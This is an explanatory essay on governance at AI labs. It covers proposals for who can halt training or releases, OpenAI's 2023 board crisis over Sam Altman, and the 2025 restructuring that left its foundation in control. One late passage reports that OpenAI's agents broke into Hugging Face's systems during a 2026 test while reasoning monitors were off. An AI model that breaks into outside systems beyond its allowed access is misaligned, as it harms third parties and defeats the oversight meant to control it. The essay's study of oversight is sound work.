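Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote *Who Can Say No?* in response to these events. They distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop a system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They want every lab to publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it?

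A satisfactory answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number others can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also describe a stop that the lab has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or state that the lab has done neither.

Anthropic's training delay meets much of this standard because it has a start date and a minimum length, and the company's chief executive publicly took responsibility for it. OpenAI's pause in August comes nearly as close. But neither episode shows whether anyone could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to continue, which is the harder test of a lab's governance.

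OpenAI's safety committee might fail the first requirement because Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named individual, not a committee. They worry that responsibility disappears in a group. But company law gives directors authority only as a body, partly so that no single person can commit the company. A lab could satisfy both the requirement and company law by letting one named person order a temporary halt and requiring the full board to decide whether to lift it.

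Rosenbacke and his co-authors are also skeptical of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and bank supervisors can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. An evaluator who is only allowed to work inside a lab and publish findings has none of these protections or powers. As of October 2026, they could find no lab that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

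A body with real powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and had used many of its powers but never the strongest ones.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes remedies without testing them on any lab. Its authors picked its 50 historical examples, which range from football referees to quarantine, as illustrations. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The authors acknowledge that naming the person in charge does nothing if that person cannot see what a system is doing or cannot shut it down.

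They ask labs to begin by publishing their answers, because this reveals nothing about their technology and doesn't require anyone to slow down. For the same reason, it would barely change the incentives in the race model. The next stage would be a contract that lets an outsider stop a lab and takes effect only once enough labs have signed. A lab that could lose years of work if stopped might still withdraw, or move the work to another country. The authors therefore expect contracts to bind only the willing labs, and think the others will need a law.

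## Can a board remove a founder? OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because they no longer trusted him. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

The fullest account comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose that OpenAI won in May 2026. Former directors and executives testified, and lawyers produced emails and text messages from the time. The messages are often better evidence than the testimony, because the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier and several still had money or reputations at stake.

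### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work for the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University.

Four of the board's six directors, a majority, could dismiss the chief executive. There were no shareholders to overrule them, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no seat on the board. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for Altman's dismissal, so the other four directors all had to agree. If one had refused, the vote would have been tied and Altman would have kept his job.

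In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam." Three people left the board during 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. On the earlier board of nine, the four directors who voted to remove Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. The board always had the legal power to dismiss him, but his critics could use it only because other directors had happened to leave.

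### What the directors knew

Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner testified the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. After more discussions, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

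Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, using emails that disappeared after being read. He feared a leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear."

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the technology chief. She had also complained to Altman directly. In a September 2022 document, she told him that constant panic and changes of priority were creating chaos, as Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. A more serious complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman had said the model did not need a review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that checked models before release (Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). She asked Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, but his account did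 not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

Sutskever repeated this story in his memo without speaking to Kwon. He also wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He suggested several people for the directors to interview but did not know whether they had interviewed any. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not talked to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He told her he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge," but he did not withdraw the accusations.

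The independent directors had evidence besides the memo. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. Zilis, who was still a director then, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Her evidence should be treated with caution because of her ties to Musk, but she and Toner agree on this point.

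McCauley had a similar experience. As she left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of GPT-4 without a required safety review. Altman had just briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *OpenAI #16*.

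By that autumn, the directors could not rely on what they heard about each other either. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to do this, and at one point supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner gone. For a part-time board, being misled by the chief executive about fellow directors is a much more serious obstacle to oversight than not hearing about a product.

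### The five days

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned within hours (Fortune, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO*, 2023). Three researchers left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

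Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile." His phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been "an evil coup."

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer horrified many people, but it was a reasonable reading of the nonprofit's purpose, which was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, with the company's survival at most a means to that end. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

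That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. The Information notes that this could have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled a call on which Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive.

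OpenAI's lawyer had an interest in the merger story because it made the directors look like friends of a competitor. She also asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with a charitable funder linked to Daniela Amodei's husband. But the merger would also have given the board people who could run a frontier lab if OpenAI's researchers left, and few such teams existed.

On Sunday the board seemed close to reinstating Altman. He complained to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back." D'Angelo was trying to get the others to agree on a new board, but Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him his proposal would not work. Murati, as interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

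Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors had explained all their reasons to her, were convinced, and did not care if everyone quit.

Microsoft announced on Monday that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. About 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign at the start of that day, and more than 750 eventually signed. Good Morning America put the total staff at about 800, so more than nine in ten had signed. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Sutskever signed too. On Tuesday night the directors agreed to reinstate Altman.

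### How support for Altman spread

Several of the people who helped bring Altman back had serious complaints about him. Murati testified that he was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

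Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a related reason. She testified that she expected staff to end up at Microsoft if Altman did not return, and that she thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person joins a group action once enough others have joined, and the number required varies from person to person. Suppose a company has 755 employees. Five will threaten to leave even if nobody else does, 50 will join once five have, 200 once 50 have, and 500 once 250 have. The first five bring in the 50, which makes 55. That is enough for the 200, which makes 255, so the last 500 join too.

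If the group of 50 were slightly more cautious and waited for ten signatures before signing, only five people would ever sign, even though nobody's opinion of the chief executive had changed. The number of signatures on a letter can therefore be a poor measure of how many people would have left on their own.

OpenAI's employees had good reasons to consider what their colleagues would do. Researchers need colleagues, so each departure made staying less attractive. The planned sale of employees' shares was also falling through, and anyone who stayed loyal to the board might be left with worthless stock in a company that everyone else had left. Signing the letter also became safer as more people signed, because no new chief executive could punish 700 people.

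Brockman's resignation made the threat believable early, because he gave up a job that the board had asked him to keep. The researchers' departures then made it harder to believe that OpenAI could carry on as before. Murati's opposition mattered even more, because she was the board's own choice to run the company. Staff did not know how much of the case against Altman had come from her, so when she turned against the board's decision, they could reasonably assume that she knew the reasons and found them weak.

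Microsoft's offer removed most of what OpenAI's employees still stood to lose by leaving. The 750 people threatening to quit could move together to a rich company under the same boss, rather than give up their salaries and scatter across the industry. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft had a plan to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff almost as soon as the board fired Altman (The American Bazaar).

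When Sutskever signed, staff could see that one of the people who had fired Altman no longer defended the decision. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, that they were close to getting the board to resign, and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason.

The board's silence weakened its position at every stage. With no official explanation, people supplied their own. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email in which Scott told colleagues on Sunday morning that the real cause of the firing was Sutskever's growing conflict with his boss. Nadella wondered about "jealousies." Employees who had heard only about a personal feud had little reason to risk their careers by supporting the board.

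The revolt may not have been entirely spontaneous. During the night of text messages, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the staff letter, so he knew about the letter and had a view on its timing. His calls may have brought in some of the early signers on whom the rest depended.

### Why the remaining directors gave in

Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him three to one, because Altman and Brockman were no longer directors. Nobody had the legal power to make the board reinstate Altman.

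The directors had expected to choose between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday, the likely alternative to his return was Altman running much the same team inside Microsoft, while the nonprofit controlled a company with almost no staff. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position in the technology would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed. Even directors willing to see the company destroyed for the sake of its mission could no longer expect its collapse to stop or slow the work, which would have moved to a company the nonprofit did not control.

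The directors could still bargain over terms. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, D'Angelo kept his, and the new board had to commission an outside review. Altman was unhappy with the proposed board, writing to Microsoft's executives "it's bullshit but i want to save this," according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. The staff never had to carry out their threat to go to Microsoft, so it is unknown how many would have left.

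### Altman's side and the outside review

Altman testified at trial, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government). He has also said that he was at first prepared to accept his dismissal. This fits a text to Murati in which he wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps," but it does not fit very well with Farrow and Marantz's description of his first day at home.

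Altman's best defense may be that the board gave him no chance to answer the accusations before the vote, and that some of them were third-hand. Farrow and Marantz, who had seen much of the material against him, found no single decisive act but described many smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people. Toner did not claim to have found a decisive act either, and testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior."

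A pattern of behavior can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but it is hard to convey in a short statement, and each example can be explained innocently. When the directors pressed Altman by phone to admit to a pattern of deception, he reportedly said, "I can't change my personality." He told The New Yorker that he did not remember saying it.

In December 2023, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that a breakdown in trust between the previous board and Altman had led to the dismissal. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman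 a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

The summary did not describe Altman's conduct or resolve whether he had lied, though his supporters could treat it as an acquittal. A board can dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it. According to the summary, the board's public statement about Altman's lack of candor accurately gave its reasons. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

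The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding is compatible with the testimony about India and GPT-4 Turbo, because the directors could have objected to what Altman said, or failed to say, about either model's review without thinking the model was dangerous.

The review warrants some caution. Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers oversaw it, and Altman had proposed both as directors while negotiating his return. OpenAI did not publish a full report. Zilis testified that the public had never learned what really happened, and Mowshowitz, drawing on The New Yorker's reporting, called the investigation "mostly fake." Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but had been too far removed from the process to judge it.

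### Was the design unworkable?

People have drawn three lessons from the crisis. Some think OpenAI's structure could never have worked, some blame the directors for using it badly, and some think no board could have beaten the company's staff and its main funder together.

If the structure was at fault, the directors should have had trouble overseeing Altman long before they fired him, and better tactics in November would not have saved them. The testimony strongly supports the first prediction. McCauley said she had joined a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors," but that it could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She and her colleagues came to have "real doubts" about what Altman told them. Part-time directors with few information sources of their own will be least able to oversee a chief executive when he or she is least candid, even though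 oversight is most needed then.

The structure made the board's job difficult, but "unworkable" seems too strong. The board did eventually learn of the executives' complaints, and its legal power to remove Altman worked as written. He lost his job the day after the directors signed the papers, and the lawyers who later reviewed the decision agreed that the directors had been entitled to make it. A board could also depend less on the chief executive by hiring its own staff or meeting senior managers alone.

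### Did the directors simply handle it badly?

If this account is right, we should find clear mistakes that drove away people who might otherwise have accepted the decision, and there were several. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, a surprising misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day. Nadella, who had no warning and never got a specific reason, called the affair "amateur city." Murati said that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

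The directors' secrecy before the vote is easier to defend. They needed all four votes, so Altman could have saved his job by winning over just one director. If a day's warning had given him a 20% chance of changing each director's mind, independently of the others, the chance that all four would hold firm would have been about 41% (0.8⁴). Warning Microsoft would have carried much the same risk, since Nadella might well have called Altman.

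Secrecy after the vote is much harder to justify. Once Altman was out, the directors could have described two or three incidents to the staff, and they had several from their own experience. They may have feared lawsuits, which Altman's texts suggest people were thinking about. They may also have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them. Toner complained that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision.

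The board's most damaging mistake was probably appointing Murati without knowing whether she would defend the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not understand how much her own support would help with that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner has an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the threshold example gives some reason to believe her, because a few people's early choices can decide what hundreds do later.

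### Could any board have won?

Murati's behavior is the best evidence that no board could have won, and that Microsoft and the staff would have backed Altman however well the directors had prepared and whatever reasons they gave. Many of the complaints were hers, and the directors went through their reasons with her on Sunday, but she still worked for Altman's return. If the full case did not persuade her, a longer public statement might not have persuaded a junior engineer with shares to sell.

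But by Sunday the company seemed about to collapse, so what she did then doesn't show what she would have done on Thursday if the directors had asked her to commit herself before they signed. She, Sutskever and Campbell all described their support for Altman as a response to that danger. If many other signers felt the same way, their support depended on the panic, and a board that had prevented the panic might have kept them on its side. However, people who have criticized their boss and then helped to restore him have reason to describe their choice as a sacrifice for the company.

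Nadella's motives are also open to interpretation. He moved so quickly to keep Altman that he may never have considered anyone else. But his complaints were about the lack of warning and explanation, and a funder worried about stability might have accepted a credible successor who had the staff's support. Investors have sometimes pushed founders out themselves, as they did with Travis Kalanick at Uber.

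Probably no board could have beaten Microsoft and nearly all of the staff at once, but it is less clear whether the two had to end up on the same side. The testimony best fits a board that made serious mistakes in a structure that left very little room for error. One case cannot show that better preparation would have been enough, especially against an opponent as well connected as Altman.

### The board afterward

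Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo made up the new board, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, according to OpenAI. Microsoft gave up that seat in July 2024. Its executives had discussed possible directors with Altman by text on November 21. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

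Musk's lawyers presented these texts as proof that Microsoft influenced a board on which it had no vote. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored him. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "too risky a proposition," but Summers joined the board anyway.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with Desmond-Hellmann and two other new directors, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could give directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. Sutskever left the company that May and Murati in September. Murati testified that the problems with Altman had continued after his return.

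Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. The board later added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs its safety committee.

Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board by the time of the trial in May 2026. The nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company created in the 2025 restructuring. If every director voted, either board could now remove Altman by majority even if he and two others voted against it.

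## Can a nonprofit keep control of a company that needs billions?

OpenAI has two boards because a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and donations never came close to covering the cost of frontier AI. Elon Musk donated about $38 million in OpenAI's first years. In 2025 the company agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft alone. For most of OpenAI's history, the nonprofit's directors have been trying to raise money from investors without giving them control.

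### The 2019 cap on profits

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. By March 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so they created a partnership under the nonprofit that could take investment but limited what investors could earn.

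OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have reached $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion, but if it reached $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit would therefore gain nothing from the cap unless OpenAI became one of the best investments in history, which its leaders thought quite possible.

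Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that these were down to single digits, and the press reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and grows a hundredfold in a little over 25, so a long-term investor might never have reached it.

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that its charter came before their returns, and the documents opened with a prominent warning. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

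### An exception for AGI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months later. It became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, according to Fortune (2019). Greg Brockman said at the time that OpenAI did not have to license any given technology to Microsoft and would refuse if a license went against the mission.

OpenAI reserved control of AGI for its nonprofit, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might use this power to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was said to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

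On paper, this was the nonprofit's strongest power over any investor. Its directors could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology OpenAI might ever make, without dismissing anyone or winning a shareholder vote. But that would have started a conflict with Microsoft, which supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute.

### Money that depended on restructuring

The capped partnership raised billions of dollars, but investors increasingly wanted ordinary shares. A capped stake is worth less to them, and a company whose investors have different caps would be awkward to list on a stock market.

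In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the $40 billion on to other investors, so the cut would have reduced its own share from $30 billion to $20 billion. That is probably why *OpenAI has an AGI problem* put the possible loss at up to $10 billion.

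OpenAI's leaders negotiated and signed these terms, and they may have wanted the change as much as the investors did. After that, anyone who wanted to keep the old structure had to explain why it was worth giving up $10 billion or more.

The deadline also helped the other parties whose cooperation OpenAI needed, since they could wait and OpenAI could not. Microsoft had to consent, and it negotiated favorable terms. Under the deal OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and now include AGI. An independent panel of experts would check any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute and became free to pursue AGI on its own.

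Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the related cloud deal but did not sue. Under the new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published in April, Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. The rate is 20%, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI owes it whether or not it builds AGI.

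OpenAI is now much more independent of Microsoft than it was in 2019. The negotiations that increased its independence also ended the nonprofit's exclusive claim to govern AGI.

### The plan to separate, and the reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed that the nonprofit give up control. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and hire staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

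Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in that state.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also said it would remove the profit caps. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, replied that what control meant was still unsettled. Reports suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire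 the new company's directors.

The attorneys general spent the summer on such details, and in late October they agreed not to object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions by OpenAI. The table draws on the statement's comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
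| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

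This history gives some support to the view that legal structure can hold a lab to its purpose, though perhaps not the kind of support its defenders would like. Nonprofit law mattered a great deal because two elected officials chose to enforce it against a plan from the nonprofit's own directors, who had a legal duty to the mission and no shareholders to please.

### Was 26% a fair price?

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for ordinary shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion (an invented figure) before reaching their caps, and that the nonprofit was entitled to 2% of payouts until then.

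| OpenAI's total payouts | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely one of the world's most valuable companies, but much worse if AGI transforms the economy, which is the outcome the profit caps were meant for.

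A warrant is meant to make up part of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which does not give the formula.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz objected that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits, along with valuable rights of control. He thought a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The best reply is that the nonprofit's claim on profits was valuable only if OpenAI could keep raising money, and investors would fund it only if it removed the caps on their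 returns. Outsiders cannot settle the argument because OpenAI has never published the caps it negotiated.

The nonprofit's financial terms improved under scrutiny. In January 2025, the stake reportedly under discussion was worth about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. In February, Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for control. By October, the OpenAI Foundation held $130 billion in shares and a warrant.

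### What the Foundation can do now

The Foundation's main power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors.

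The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the shareholders as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. They may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes match the stakes at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's 26% is too small to block a removal on its own. But overriding the Foundation would take about nine-tenths of the other votes, so Microsoft could prevent a removal by siding with it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so the power is more useful for harassing its directors than for taking over the board.

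On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, such as prices or lobbying, they have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission with other interests, including shareholders'. OpenAI has not published how it decides which issues count as safety and security. Financial arguments could also still affect decisions on those issues, because a director who believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead could conclude that losing revenue harms the mission.

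The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and sees its directors' papers but cannot vote. OpenAI has kept private a September 2024 document that describes the committee's powers more fully.

The attorneys general arranged to monitor all this. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must warn California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

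### Has the safety committee used its power?

When the settlement came out, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The following May, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favor. The testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than a written power, because it describes products that came out later than the company had planned. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost. Management may have accepted the delays because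 it respects the committee, or because the committee only asked for delays that were easy to accept.

The same review found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization."

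The Foundation could provide the missing staff without more money or legal power. Under the settlement, the company must lend it people and technology for free, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the committee has no analysts, its members' colleagues on that board probably haven't insisted on any.

This mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests. Not For Private Gain considers this possible noncompliance with the mission-only rule. That seems hard to establish, since the rule governs what directors may weigh, and the staff may have misjudged the danger. The committee is now overseeing OpenAI's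 investigation. It is still unknown whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs beforehand.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, observe the company's board without a vote, Stokel-Walker reported. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026.

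The settlement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year, credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum but suggests that it wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Even if that is right, OpenAI could have met the requirement by moving a director less demanding than Christiano off the company's board.

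Critics think the overlap defeats the design. The Foundation's power over the company consists largely of appointing and removing its directors, and the nine people who sit on both boards would have to judge themselves. To win a vote in a full meeting, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of those nine. If the nine come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation will not use its most important power in practice.

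OpenAI's directors also have outside interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own Cerebras shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The company must have a majority of independent directors, but its board decides who counts as independent.

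OpenAI says the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's to avoid "fragmented governance." There is some support for this in recent history, since the directors who fired Altman in 2023 knew too little about the business. Directors who also sit on the company's board will at least see its papers. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might be more loyal to the mission but easier to mislead.

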